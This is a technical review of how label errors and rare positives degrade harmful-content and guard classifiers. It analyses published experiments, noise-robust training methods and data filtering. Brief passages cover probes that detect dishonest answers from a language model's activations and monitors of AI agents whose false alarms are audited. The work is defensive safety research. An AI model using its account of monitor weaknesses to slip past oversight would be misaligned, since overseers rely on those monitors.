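Other labels were probably right when the annotator assigned them. For example, "Yes, that is the one" is labelled unsafe in Aegis 2.0 because the annotator had read the conversation around it, but the classifier receives only that fragment. Relabelling won't help here unless the developers also give the classifier that conversation.

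The rest depend on policy. OpenAI's test set labels some first-person accounts of accidents and past self-harm as unsafe, and Zaratiana and colleagues think "safe" is a defensible label. People who disagree about such messages may all be applying their own standard correctly. Ghosh and colleagues made this choice explicit by creating the "Needs Caution" label. They count those examples as safe for training, which makes 52% of the human-labelled set positive. A stricter developer could count them as unsafe, which would change 13% of the labels and raise the positive share to 65% without anyone having made a mistake.

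The same thing happens less visibly when researchers convert ratings into labels. In Civil Comments, each comment is scored by the share of raters who found it toxic. Zhu, Wang and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if that share reached 30%. A comment that 25% of raters found toxic is therefore labeled harmless, though an annotator with a lower threshold would label it toxic. Some of the 20% error rate must come from these different standards.

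The distinction affects the shape of the decline, because performance drops at a sharp threshold only if the content is easy to judge. Agreement of 74% to 78% suggests that safety datasets contain many disputed messages, so a gradual decline is more likely.

### Where errors cluster

Averages also hide errors that are concentrated in one kind of content. The clearest measured case is the one described earlier, in which annotators judged tweets differently depending on the dialect. Words that refer to groups of people cause a related problem. Early versions of OpenAI's moderation model classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues traced a similar error to the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful. Those labels may all have been correct, but a skewed choice of examples can teach a classifier the same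 false pattern as biased labels, so correcting the labels wouldn't always remove it.

Aegis 2.0 shows the effect of clustered label errors. Its annotators labelled whole conversations. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the chatbot refuses, the conversation is unsafe but the response is safe. When Ghosh and colleagues gave responses the label of the whole conversation, every refusal of a harmful request was therefore mislabelled. The guard model trained on these labels had an F1 of 0.51 and 0.52 on two sets of responses, which they describe as chance performance. With response labels from a jury of three language models, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.88. The model trained on the conversation labels still identified harmful prompts, with an F1 of about 0.79 on both sets of prompts. Performance failed only on the task where one common kind of content was consistently mislabelled, as the argument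 for local thresholds predicts. However, the experiment compared only two sets of labels, so it can't show how abruptly performance falls as such errors accumulate.

Model-made labels can spread a cluster of errors from one dataset to another. Ghosh and colleagues chose the models and instructions for their jury by how well the resulting labels matched the WildGuard classifier's on 2,000 examples. WildGuard was trained largely on GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 consistently misjudged some kind of request, the jury's labels may repeat the mistake, and it would look correct because the two datasets agree.

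There is less evidence about harm that people express indirectly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues note that some annotators call a post harmful only if it contains offensive words, while others also count milder trolling. Missed positives should therefore be concentrated in posts without obvious keywords, but the researchers don't measure this.

Labels are more likely to be wrong for dual-use requests, because an attacker and a defender can use the same words. Kramár and colleagues point out that cyberattack prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests for help with security. Alfano and colleagues treat techniques such as network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is malicious, which may not be clear from the text. When their labelling model is uncertain, their method moves to more specific questions or follows both possible answers, and it assigns a label only if every path leads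 to the same verdict. Pieces of text without a label remain as context but don't contribute directly to training.

Omitting these pieces probably lowers the error rate, but it gives the classifier the least guidance on the requests that are hardest to judge. A test that also omits them would make the classifier look better than it is on real traffic. The omission may matter less for whether performance collapses, because according to the theory of rare classes described earlier, errors close to the boundary between harmful and harmless can do much less damage than errors scattered through the data.

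Audits that compare the labels of similar texts are poorly suited to finding clusters of errors. The algorithm of Zhu, Wang and colleagues looks for labels that differ from those of similar comments. If annotators mislabel nearly every message in one dialect, the wrong labels match one another and the algorithm does not flag them. This may be one reason why human reviewers found so many errors among the comments that the algorithm had not flagged.

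### Two datasets on the contamination curve

WildGuardTrain and Civil Comments have enough published figures for a rough placement. The calculation for WildGuardTrain uses GPT-4's 8% disagreement with human votes as the error rate for all its prompt labels. The calculation for Civil Comments treats every label that the in-house annotators rejected as wrong. Neither source reports the full split between missed positives and false positives, so the table gives the possible range, followed by an estimate that depends on a further assumption.

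| | WildGuardTrain prompts | Civil Comments, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled positive | 53% (from published counts) | 14% (published) |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 8% (estimated) | 20% (estimated) |
| Contamination, possible range | 0–15% | 2.5–99% |
| Contamination, single estimate | 7%, if *m* equals *f* | 21%, if unflagged labels of both kinds are equally often wrong |
| Missed-positive rate, possible range | 0–13% | at least 59% |

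WildGuardTrain's overall error rate is far from any breaking point. Even if all its errors were in the same direction, no more than about 15% of either class would have wrong labels. The share could be higher for difficult prompts, since Ferrao and colleagues changed 28% of the labels when they relabelled hard ones. But 28% is still well below half, and the theory of limited data predicts that performance declines gradually in this range if errors are random.

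The missed-positive rate for Civil Comments is high because the dataset has more wrong labels than toxic labels. Even if every toxic label were wrong, the remaining errors would have to be toxic comments labelled harmless. Whatever the split between the two kinds of error, annotators would have missed at least 59% of the comments that the in-house reviewers consider toxic. If those misses were random, an ideal classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 should flag nothing.

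BERT, an older and fairly small language model, did not collapse when Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained it on the original toxicity labels. It reached an F1 of 70% when tested on more labels of the same kind. This is probably because the labels mostly missed milder comments, which fell below the 30% line. Comments that almost everyone finds toxic kept their labels, so the classifier could learn to flag them. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier will collapse. A better prediction requires the error rate within each kind of content, which neither dataset reports.

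Performance comes much closer to a collapse on another label in the same collection, severe toxicity, where BERT's F1 was only 8% and that of GPT-2, another early language model, was 2%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues counted a comment as severely toxic if at least 10% of raters called it that. Many positive labels rest on a small minority of raters, and a different group might not have assigned them. The ideal score for such comments would often be below 0.5, so a classifier with that cutoff would flag almost none of them. But the 10% rule can't be the whole cause, because BERT reached 34% on threats, which were labelled by the same rule. Severe toxicity may be rarer than threats or harder to recognise. An AUC for the same models would show whether they had failed to learn the concept or had only given severely toxic comments scores that were too low.

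## What direct tests on safety classifiers show

Nobody knows exactly which labels in WildGuardTrain or Civil Comments are wrong, so these datasets can't show how much damage a given number of errors does. A few researchers have instead deliberately changed the training data of harmful-content classifiers, some by flipping labels at random and others by changing the share of positives.

### Flipping a guard's training labels

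The most direct test of label noise is in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, the June 2026 paper that introduced LeanGuard. Its training set contains 127,465 conversations, each labeled for whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether the response is harmful. The experiment flipped each label with a probability of 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, then used the resulting data to train LeanGuard and T5, an older network about half LeanGuard's size that writes its verdict as text. The scores below are F1 on public test sets, averaged over the three labeling tasks.

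| Labels flipped | LeanGuard F1 | Loss from the previous level | T5 F1 | Loss from the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | | 80.02 | |
| 10% | 82.16 | 0.88 | 78.68 | 1.34 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 0.62 | 76.99 | 1.69 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 0.98 | 75.43 | 1.56 |

A straight line accounts for 99% of the variation in LeanGuard's scores and nearly all of it in T5's, although T5's score falls almost twice as much per step. With 10% of its training labels flipped, LeanGuard still scored slightly higher (82.16) than a reasoning guard three times its size trained on the unaltered labels (82.05).

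The small differences between LeanGuard's steps mean little, because three runs on unaltered labels that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.26 points. With one seed per noise level, that variation could hide a mild bend in the curve. The average could also hide a steeper decline on one task, since a third of it measures how well the models recognise refusals rather than harm.

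Both models made only one pass over the training data, which probably helped them, since networks tend to memorise wrong labels on later passes. Longer training on the unaltered labels raised LeanGuard's F1 to 83.37, but the paper doesn't report results for longer training on flipped labels.

The paper also argues that guards which reason before answering are no more robust to label noise. When a reasoning guard wrote out its reasoning again, its verdict changed for only 5% of inputs, so a guard that had learned a wrong verdict would rarely correct it by reasoning. This inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the paper did not train a reasoning guard on flipped labels.

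### Why the straight line can't rule out a cliff

The experiment stopped at 30% symmetric noise, well below the 50% tipping point for two classes. The original labels also contain errors, but too few to bring the total to 50%. If 8% of them are wrong, as estimated for WildGuardTrain, flipping 30% of the labels at random makes 33% wrong in total.

A calculation suggests that all four noise levels lie on the flat part of the curve. In the simple model of limited data described earlier, flipping a share ε of the labels in a balanced set has the same effect as keeping only (1 − 2ε)² of the examples with clean labels. Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% would then be like training on 64%, 36% and 16% of the data. LeanGuard's results allow a rough check of this rule because it was also trained on a quarter of the data, which should match flipping 25% of the labels. That training run gave an F1 of 81.43.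 The midpoint between the scores for 20% and 30% noise is 81.05, a small difference given the variation between runs.

By the same rule, flipping 40% of the labels would leave the equivalent of about 5,100 examples, and flipping 45% would leave about 1,300. As a small training set grows, LeanGuard's F1 rises steeply at first and then levels off. F1 should therefore start to fall steeply somewhere beyond 30% flipped labels, where the experiment has no data.

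The noise was also random, so it couldn't produce the local thresholds that arise when errors cluster. Flipping 30% of labels at random lowered LeanGuard's performance by only 2.5 points, whereas mislabelled refusals reduced Ghosh and colleagues' guard to chance-level performance on responses.

Finally, harmful content is common in this training set, which Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) assembled from four public datasets for *GuardReasoner*. WildGuardTrain supplies 68% of the examples, and about 53% of its prompts are harmful. Between 36% and 68% of all the prompts must therefore be harmful, whatever the other three datasets contain. The real chatbot requests in ToxicChat make up only 2% of the examples.

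The contamination formula shows how much this matters. The following figures are calculations, not experimental results:

| Labels flipped | Wrong positive labels, 50% base rate | Wrong positive labels, 10% base rate | Wrong positive labels, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 79% | 98% |

At a 1% base rate, a set of 127,465 conversations would contain about 1,275 positives. Flipping 10% of all labels would leave about 1,150 of these labeled positive and mislabel about 12,600 harmless conversations as positive. By the earlier estimate of surviving information, the set would then contain about as much information as a clean set with 84 positives. A balanced set of the same size and error rate would keep 64% of its information, about as much as a clean set with 40,800 positives.

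Labels from annotators who mislabel a tenth of all harmless messages would be unusable at a 1% base rate, so this doesn't predict results on real datasets. But it does mean that LeanGuard's tolerance of 10% noise is very weak evidence of how many errors a team can accept when it labels random traffic.

### Recall at a strict cutoff

With the cutoff set to flag 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Both models were trained on unaltered labels, so these figures don't measure robustness to label noise. The paper attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so distinguish poorly among the highest-ranked items. Poor calibration can't be the cause, because this measure depends only on the order of the scores.

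The noise experiment measured only F1, so it does not show how quickly the 44.8% would fall as label errors accumulate. That figure could fall faster than F1. If the scores of harmful and harmless content form two bell curves of equal width and the classes are equally common, a drop in F1 from 83.04 to 80.56 corresponds to a drop in recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 34% to 27%. Recall would lose about a fifth of its value, compared with 3% for F1. The decline would still be gradual, but it would matter more to an operator than the F1 figures suggest.

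### Flipped labels on toxic comments

In October 2026, Jo, Kim and colleagues tested the same noise levels on less balanced data in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They trained BERT on 269,038 comments from Civil Comments and flipped up to 30% of the labels. They grouped comments by which of eight identities they mention, such as "Muslim" or "female", and by whether they are toxic, which gave 16 groups. They then measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. Accuracy in a toxic group is the same as recall, and in a non-toxic group it is the share of comments that the classifier correctly does not flag.

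| Training method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 69.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 50.1% |
| AFR | 66.2% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| KNN-RAD | 69.6% | 65.0% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| POTER | 71.0% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 63.1% |

No method shows a plateau followed by a collapse. Group DRO comes closest to a sudden drop, but it loses 11 points when the first 10% of labels are flipped and almost nothing when the next 10% are, so the drop comes before any plateau. The method concentrates on the groups where the model makes the largest errors, and mislabelled comments can distort that choice because they also produce large errors. At 30% noise, its accuracy on the worst group is no better than chance, although the results varied widely between runs.

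The other three methods decline by 3 to 8 points. AFR normally gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. Jo and colleagues explain that when labels are noisy, tuning on the validation set pushes AFR toward nearly equal weights, and that AFR also balances the two classes. The choice of training method therefore affected the size and shape of the decline more here than in the comparison of LeanGuard with T5.

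These curves probably overstate how well the methods perform, because all four used a validation set to which the researchers had added no errors. Jo and colleagues don't report how ordinary training performs on flipped labels, which most developers would want to know first. With unaltered labels, ordinary training classified 92.1% of all comments correctly but only 58.6% of those in the worst group. The unaltered labels also contain errors. The rate estimated earlier for this collection was about 20%, although that estimate set the threshold for toxicity at 30% of raters and Jo and colleagues set it at 50%.

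The same study tested clustered errors, but only on photographs of birds, with the errors confined to two rare groups. As the error rate in those groups rose from 40% to 50%, the worst-group accuracy of KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by comparing similar examples, fell from 53% to 18%. The accuracy of POTER, which weights training images by their similarity to a trusted set, fell by only 2 points. The first result looks like a local threshold, but the second shows that it isn't inevitable. Testing both methods on toxic comments would show whether the same happens there.

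### Changing the share of safe examples

Other experiments keep the labels unchanged and vary the numbers of positives and negatives in the training data. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on more than 1.19 million examples. In preliminary experiments, the team compared a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples to one with twice the proportion of safe examples. Training on the second set made the model more permissive, and some borderline test items changed from unsafe to safe. The report gives no figures for this effect.

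This result is expected when the cutoff is fixed at 0.50. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds that an ideal classifier assigns to "unsafe". An item that scored 0.60 after balanced training would score 0.43, and every item between 0.50 and 0.67 would switch to safe. Lowering the cutoff would reverse the whole effect.

Qwen Team used this sensitivity to find disputed labels:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
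2. On each half they trained two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples.
3. Both models then labelled the other half.
4. Where the two models disagreed, the team replaced the label with "controversial".

(The report calls the model with extra safe examples "Strict" and describes it as inclined to answer "unsafe", which contradicts the team's own finding. The names are probably swapped. It makes no difference to the procedure, which depends only on disagreement.)

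The team then split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct the remaining labels. The team reports that this effectively reduced annotation errors, but doesn't state how many labels changed or how many of the changes were right. The original labels came largely from votes among Qwen models, and those votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set. A teacher from the same family may share some of these models' mistakes.

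Operators of the finished models can treat controversial content as either safe or unsafe without retraining. For the 8-billion-parameter version, treating it as unsafe lowers F1 on ToxicChat prompts from 82.8 to 68.9 but raises F1 on the original Aegis test set from 76.0 to 91.4. These differences are five to six times the 2.5 points that LeanGuard lost when 30% of its labels were flipped. The model itself doesn't change, so the differences come entirely from how well its policy matches the test set's.

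### A guard trained at 7% positives

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, trained a guard for prompts written in Taiwan, where political terms, slang and mixtures of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien cause general-purpose guards to misclassify prompts. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, on 16,267 prompts. Only 7.18% of these were unsafe, which is unusually low for a guard's training set. The fine-tuned guard's false-positive rate was 0.2%. It rose to 0.9% when they trained on balanced classes, and to 1.7% when they also left out the unsafe prompts that a language model had written for the dataset.

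The direction of the effect agrees with the Qwen finding that a guard trained mostly on safe prompts flags less. But balancing the classes probably changed more than their proportions. The dataset has 1,302 unsafe prompts, so a balanced set can contain at most 2,604 different prompts, or 1,338 without the model-written ones. Training on far fewer kinds of harmless prompt could have caused some of the extra false alarms. The false alarms are also few, roughly 3, 16 and 29 if the rates come from the 1,867 prompts held out for testing.

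Some of the "safe" labels may also be wrong. At least two people checked each prompt that automatic tools had selected for annotation, but most of the 16,832 safe prompts are ones that the tools had scored as low in toxicity. The tools were general-purpose ones from Google and OpenAI, and they may well miss unsafe prompts written in local slang. Any prompts they missed would be labelled "safe" in both training and testing, so a guard that learned to ignore them would get a higher test score.

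Even 7.18% may be far above the real base rate. Chu and colleagues chose that figure to match ToxicChat. One of their two sources was a log of real conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot. Screening and annotation found only 48 unsafe prompts among the log's 21,012 distinct prompts, or 0.2%. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the prompts that the screening tools didn't flag.

### An older comparison with a dramatic drop

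The largest published effect of class share on a harmful-content classifier comes from an older experiment on hate speech. *AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT classifiers trained on two versions of Dynabench, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. The full version has 41,094 texts, 46% of which are hateful. The other is a random sample of 6,124 texts, of which 512 (8%) are hateful.

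| | Full dataset | Imbalanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 18,962 | 512 |
| Other texts | 22,132 | 5,612 |
| Recall | 79.4% | 9.1% |
| False-positive rate | 27.4% | 1.9% |

Recall fell by 70 points without any added label noise. Yin and colleagues conclude that class distribution is the main reason for such differences, but the sample also had 1/37 as many hateful texts and about 1/7 as many texts overall. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a low share of hateful texts from the effect of having few of them.

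Much of the drop also comes from the cutoff. The false-positive rate fell at the same time, which means the classifier was flagging fewer texts of both kinds. Suppose the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width. Then a classifier that separated the classes as well as the one trained on the full dataset would still have caught only about 26% of hateful texts at a false-positive rate of 1.9%. By this estimate, flagging less accounts for about 54 of the 70 points, and a weaker ability to tell the classes apart accounts for the other 17 or so. AUC would fall from about 0.84 to 0.70, which is serious but much less dramatic than the 70-point drop.

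The paper also gives evidence against a universal ratio at which BERT fails. A second dataset, of misogynistic Reddit posts, has exactly as many positives and as many negatives as the imbalanced sample, but BERT's recall on it was 30%, three times its recall on that sample. The difference must come from the content and its labels, and texts written to fool classifiers are likely to be harder to classify. AnnoBERT, which adds information about how each annotator tends to label, caught 25% of the hateful texts in the imbalanced sample, but its false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 2% for BERT.

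### When extra negatives help

Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding negatives raised recall in their spam experiments. This seems to contradict the results above, but they trained and measured their probes differently. Most of the probes gave the two classes equal total weight, however many examples each contained, so extra negatives didn't bias them against flagging. Tyagi and Heimersheim also reset each probe's cutoff to a 1% false-positive rate. This left only the benefit of training on more harmless examples.

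The benefit was similar but smaller on a task closer to AI safety, where probes used the internal activations of a language model with 70 billion parameters to detect dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 dishonest examples, training on 340 honest ones instead of an equal number of each raised the five best probes' AUC by an average of 0.055 and their recall by 3.4 percentage points.

The benefit did not carry over fully to new kinds of content. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered recall by 3 points with 1 to 10 positives and by 6 points with 50 to 150. AUC changed by only about 0.01 in both cases, so safety teams that choose their class balance by AUC alone could miss a drop in recall.

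Adding positives written by a language model also helped only up to a point. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Probes trained on 10 or 20 times as many examples did worse than those trained with smaller increases, probably because they learned the language model's style. None of these experiments included wrong labels, and the researchers removed examples that the underlying language model misclassified. The data were therefore cleaner and easier to classify than a safety team could expect for a new kind of harm.

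### No test of rarity and noise together

A search for direct tests on toxicity, misuse and activation-probe classifiers, focused on 2025 and 2026, found none that varies label noise and class share together. One may exist, but the experiments above each vary one and hold the other fixed. Some recent work on serious misuse varies neither. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors of requests for help with biological weapons on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They compared model designs at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range that matters in deployment, but kept the labels and class balance the same throughout.

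Adding LeanGuard's performance loss from label noise to BERT's loss from scarce positives wouldn't reliably estimate their combined effect, because the two problems may make each other worse. The models, tasks and measures also differ.

The study by Jo and colleagues comes closest, because the share of toxic comments in their data varies with the identity mentioned, from 9% for Christians to 31% for Black people. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore makes about 52% of the positive labels wrong for comments that mention Christians and about 20% for those that mention Black people. At 30% noise, the figures are 81% and 48%. If this contamination causes the damage, recall should fall faster for toxic comments about Christians. Differences in language between the topics would complicate the comparison, but results for each identity would give a first indication. However, the published noise results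 include only the accuracy for the worst of the 16 groups, without identifying it.

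## Whether cleaning and noise-aware training recover the loss

Researchers have developed many remedies for rare positives and many for wrong labels, but applying one of each may not solve both problems. Methods for noisy labels often identify errors by a feature that correctly labelled rare positives also have.

### Why rare positives look like errors

Sample selection is a common way to clean data during training. The network first trains on all the examples, then only on those with a low loss, which is the penalty for the gap between an example's score and its label. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. Methods for class imbalance often give high-loss examples extra weight instead, because many of them come from the rare class, which the network has not learned well.

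In the running example, annotators gave positive labels to 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages and to 990 harmless ones, so 1,190 of the 100,000 labels are wrong. Applying both kinds of method could go as follows:

1. Training first lowers every score to about 0.018, the share of positive labels.
2. At that score, the loss is 0.018 for a labelled negative and 4.0 for a labelled positive, whether or not the label is right.
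3. A selection method that knows the error rate discards the 1,190 examples with the highest loss. All of them are labelled positives.
4. If the network can't yet tell harmful messages from harmless ones, about 530 of the discarded labels are correct. Roughly 270 correct positive labels and 330 wrong ones remain, so contamination is still 55%.
5. The imbalance method then gives the remaining positives extra weight, including the wrong ones.

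Selection improves as the network learns, but it stays biased against rare positives for some time. Suppose the network now scores one kind of harmful message at 0.2. Such a message has a loss of 1.6 if annotators labelled it correctly and 0.2 if they missed it, so selection discards the correct label first. This continues until the network scores these messages above 0.5, which takes longer because the correct labels are being discarded.

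*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* documents this failure on a seven-class set of skin-lesion images with 20% feature-dependent noise. Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, discarded every correctly labelled image of two small classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. DISC, which sets a confidence threshold for each example and relabels some of the rejected ones, discarded every correctly labelled image of one class.

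The table gives overall accuracy at the end of training on the skin images and on the long-tailed tissue images described earlier.

| Training method | Skin, 20% noise | Skin, 50% noise | Tissue, 20% noise | Tissue, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.0% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| Co-teaching | 73.1% | 65.7% | 87.6% | 71.0% |
| DISC | 79.5% | 68.2% | 88.2% | 72.0% |

On the skin images at 50% noise, the apparent gain from selection came from the largest class, and both selection methods, Co-teaching and DISC, did worse than standard training on most classes. Much of the gain also disappears if training stops earlier. When the researchers chose the stopping point by accuracy on a noisy validation set, standard training reached 66.5%, Co-teaching 66.2% and DISC 68.7%. On the tissue images at the same noise level, selection still led by 5 to 7 points.

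Labels with real clinical errors were harder still. On photographs used to grade diabetic eye disease, standard training ended at 65.6% accuracy, Co-teaching at 62.4% and DISC at 54.0%. DISC classified almost no images correctly outside one class. Its accuracy rose to 68.5% when the researchers gave it a separate confidence threshold for each class and made two changes to its training penalty. Because they made all three changes together, the benefit of the class thresholds alone is unknown.

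Selecting within each class helps, though, because it compares labelled positives only with one another, so the high loss they all share no longer matters. Suppose the network separates the classes with *D* at 4 and the developer keeps the 800 highest-scoring of the 1,790 labelled positives. If the errors are random, about 780 of those 800 will be truly harmful. With *D* at 2, about 660 will be, and the 140 harmful messages lost will be the hardest to recognise. The developer also has to know what share of the labelled positives are wrong (55%), because the overall error rate of 1.2% does not indicate how many positives to drop.

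Some newer methods address both rare classes and wrong labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) adds sampling that favours small classes to a selection method. On photographs with imbalanced classes, the combined method beat RCAL, another method for the same problem, by 1.29% with 40% noise and by 0.24% with 50%. BalanceMix, the method in *Toward Robustness in Multi-label Classification* (2023), corrects doubtful labels as well as selecting among them. When the noise consisted of missing positive labels, it did better on the rarest classes than a method designed only for missing labels.

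### Correcting the penalty

Loss correction leaves the data alone and changes what the network has to match. If *p* is the network's estimate that a message is harmful, training compares the label not with *p* but with

(1 − m − f)p + f

which is the chance of a positive label given that estimate. If the developer has the right error rates, the expected share of false labels no longer pushes the estimate up.

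The correction is fragile when positives are rare. If *N* of the 100,000 messages are harmful, annotators should produce (1 − *m*)*N* + *f*(100,000 − *N*) positive labels. Setting this equal to the 1,790 actual ones gives

N = (1,790 − 100,000f) / (1 − m − f)

The true answer is 1,000. A developer who has *m* right but misjudges *f* gets something quite different:

| Assumed false-label rate (f) | Implied number of harmful messages | Implied contamination |
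|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,623 | 27% |
| 1.0% (correct) | 1,000 | 55% |
| 1.5% | 369 | 83% |
| 2.0% | −269 | over 100% |

Assuming a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 1% makes the estimated number of harmful messages negative. In a balanced dataset with the same error rates, the same mistake would lower the estimate only from 50,000 to about 49,400.

Overestimating *f* during training mainly distorts the network's estimates for messages it can't yet separate into harmful and harmless, which early in training is nearly all of them. If 1% of these messages are harmful, a correction that assumes *f* is 1.5% teaches the network to estimate 0.4%, and one that assumes 2% pushes the estimate to zero. Estimates for clearly harmful messages change much less, because these messages are labeled positive 80% of the time and the correction still maps that rate to a probability close to 1.

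Developers can estimate *f* by having experts recheck a small random sample of the labelled positives. Rechecking 400 would give the contamination to within about 5 percentage points, and therefore *f* to within about 0.1. To reach the same precision by checking random harmless messages, the experts would need to check about 38,000.

*m* is harder to measure because it requires a supply of known positives. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, estimated both rates from online comments on which human raters were nearly unanimous, and got 5% for *f* and 40% for *m*. Too few comments had unanimous "toxic" votes, so they accepted 90% agreement for those, and they still expected the 40% to be unreliable. Their noisy labels were probabilities from other models, so the 5% is an average score for harmless comments, not a share of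 flipped labels. They also noticed that the correction encouraged the network to push its outputs much closer to zero.

The medical benchmark included two methods that estimate error rates from the noisy data themselves. On the skin images with 50% feature-dependent noise, they reached 18% and 38% accuracy, compared with 55% for standard training. On the nearly balanced tissue images with the same noise, they scored only 2 to 4 points below standard training. This noise violates the methods' assumptions on both datasets, so class imbalance may explain the larger gap on the skin images, although two other imbalanced datasets showed much smaller gaps.

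Even when loss correction works, it does little to improve how the classifier ranks examples. With unlimited data, it reverses the linear change that wrong labels make to the predicted probabilities, which developers can also account for by moving the cutoff. Loss correction does give them usable probabilities, but it can't recover the information that the wrong labels destroyed.

### Learning from known examples and an unlabelled pool

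Some teams have a set of confirmed positives and a large body of unlabelled traffic. Positive-unlabelled learning treats that traffic as a mixture of both classes instead of calling it all negative. If the confirmed positives are a random sample of all positives, the missing labels are class-dependent noise that affects only positives, which leaves the ideal ranking intact. The sample is often not random, because confirmed positives usually come from user reports or an existing classifier, which favour obvious harm.

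Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, study a problem where the sample is far from random. Safety monitors watch AI agents as they use tools and raise an alarm when the behaviour looks unsafe. In four combinations of monitor and dataset, between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false. Yan and colleagues wanted human reviewers to see the most likely false alarms first. Because they are searching for false alarms, their "positive" class is safe behaviour.

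Training for each combination used 40 records of agent behaviour that were verified as safe and had raised no alarm, plus a pool of unlabelled alarms. The 40 records are poor examples of the false alarms that reviewers need to find, because the monitor did not flag them. The method therefore shifts the internal representation of each safe record toward the boundary between accepted and flagged behaviour. It also reduces the penalty for giving a high safety score to an alarm that might be false. Several models trained this way then rank the alarms, and a final model learns from their median ranking. A last step adjusts the order using relations among similar alarms.

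The test contained 510 alarms, of which 239 were false:

| Order of review | False alarms in the first 27 | False alarms in the first 104 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 13 | 49 | 0.50 |
| Monitor's own score | 12 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Language model as judge | 18 | 50 | 0.57 |
| PULDA, the best earlier method | 17 | 53 | 0.59 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 23 | 65 | 0.62 |

The top of the queue improved considerably, but the ranking as a whole stayed weak. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, the method found 94 false alarms in the first 5% of the queue, compared with 66 for PULDA. More verified examples also helped, raising AUPRC in the main test from 0.59 with 10 safe records to 0.66 with 80.

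False alarms were common in the main test, so the test doesn't show how the method would find a rare class. The method may be more useful for cleaning a rare class's labels. A contaminated set of labelled positives resembles a pool of alarms, and the 55% contamination in the running example falls within the range that Yan and colleagues observed. If the method worked as well on training labels, reviewers using it would at first find wrong labels almost twice as fast as by checking at random. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the method would need some verified harmless examples. It also uses the features of the alarms it ranks, so it needs some refitting for each new batch.

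### The filters behind current guard models

Developers of guard models often filter their data before training. *Shieldstral* describes a language model that checks the labels of public safety datasets. The developers removed every sample where this model disagreed with the recorded label, either on whether the content was safe or on which category it violated. The paper's ablations compare data sources, fine-tuning methods and ways of merging models, but they don't compare filtered with unfiltered labels, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

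A calculation suggests that such a filter can help a great deal on average. Suppose the checking model correctly flags 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors. In the running example, the filter would discard a tenth of the correct positive labels, keeping 720 of 800, but would keep only 20 of the 990 wrong ones. Contamination would drop from 55% to under 3%, and the positive class would be equivalent to about 700 clean examples instead of 350.

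The average doesn't show how cleaning affects the labels on harm that the checking model doesn't recognise. Take 100 messages in coded slang, all harmful, of which annotators labelled 80 correctly. If the checking model recognises only 10% of such messages, its output matches 8 of the 80 correct labels and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. The filter keeps only those 26 messages, of which 69% are labelled harmless, up from 20% before cleaning. Because cleaning pushes this share past the 50% tipping point, an ideal classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would stop flagging this kind of message. The same thing happens whenever the checking model's recall on some kind of harm is lower than the annotators' missed-positive rate for it.

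For images, *Shieldstral* used a different model as the filter and set a strict threshold for the plentiful negatives and a lenient one for the rare violations. This keeps more true positives but also more false labels. It is sensible if the violations come from reliable datasets, but risky if more than half of them are mislabeled.

In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) filtered training examples by their effect on a trusted validation set, rather than by another model's verdict. They built a video guard from the public part of SafeWatch, a dataset with mostly automatic labels. After fine-tuning a model on these noisy labels, they calculated how each training video would change the model's parameters and whether that change would raise or lower the loss on each of 644 validation videos. They kept a training video only if, on average, it lowered the loss on validation videos of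 its own category and did not raise the loss across the whole validation set.

The filter kept 48,337 videos, about 40% of the public data. Unlike loss-based selection, it removed the smallest share of videos from the rarest category. It removed 27% of the videos of illegal activities, which made up 2% of the data, compared with 57% of the safe videos and 80% of the violent ones. Comparing each video with its own category probably protected the rarest one, as it should in theory.

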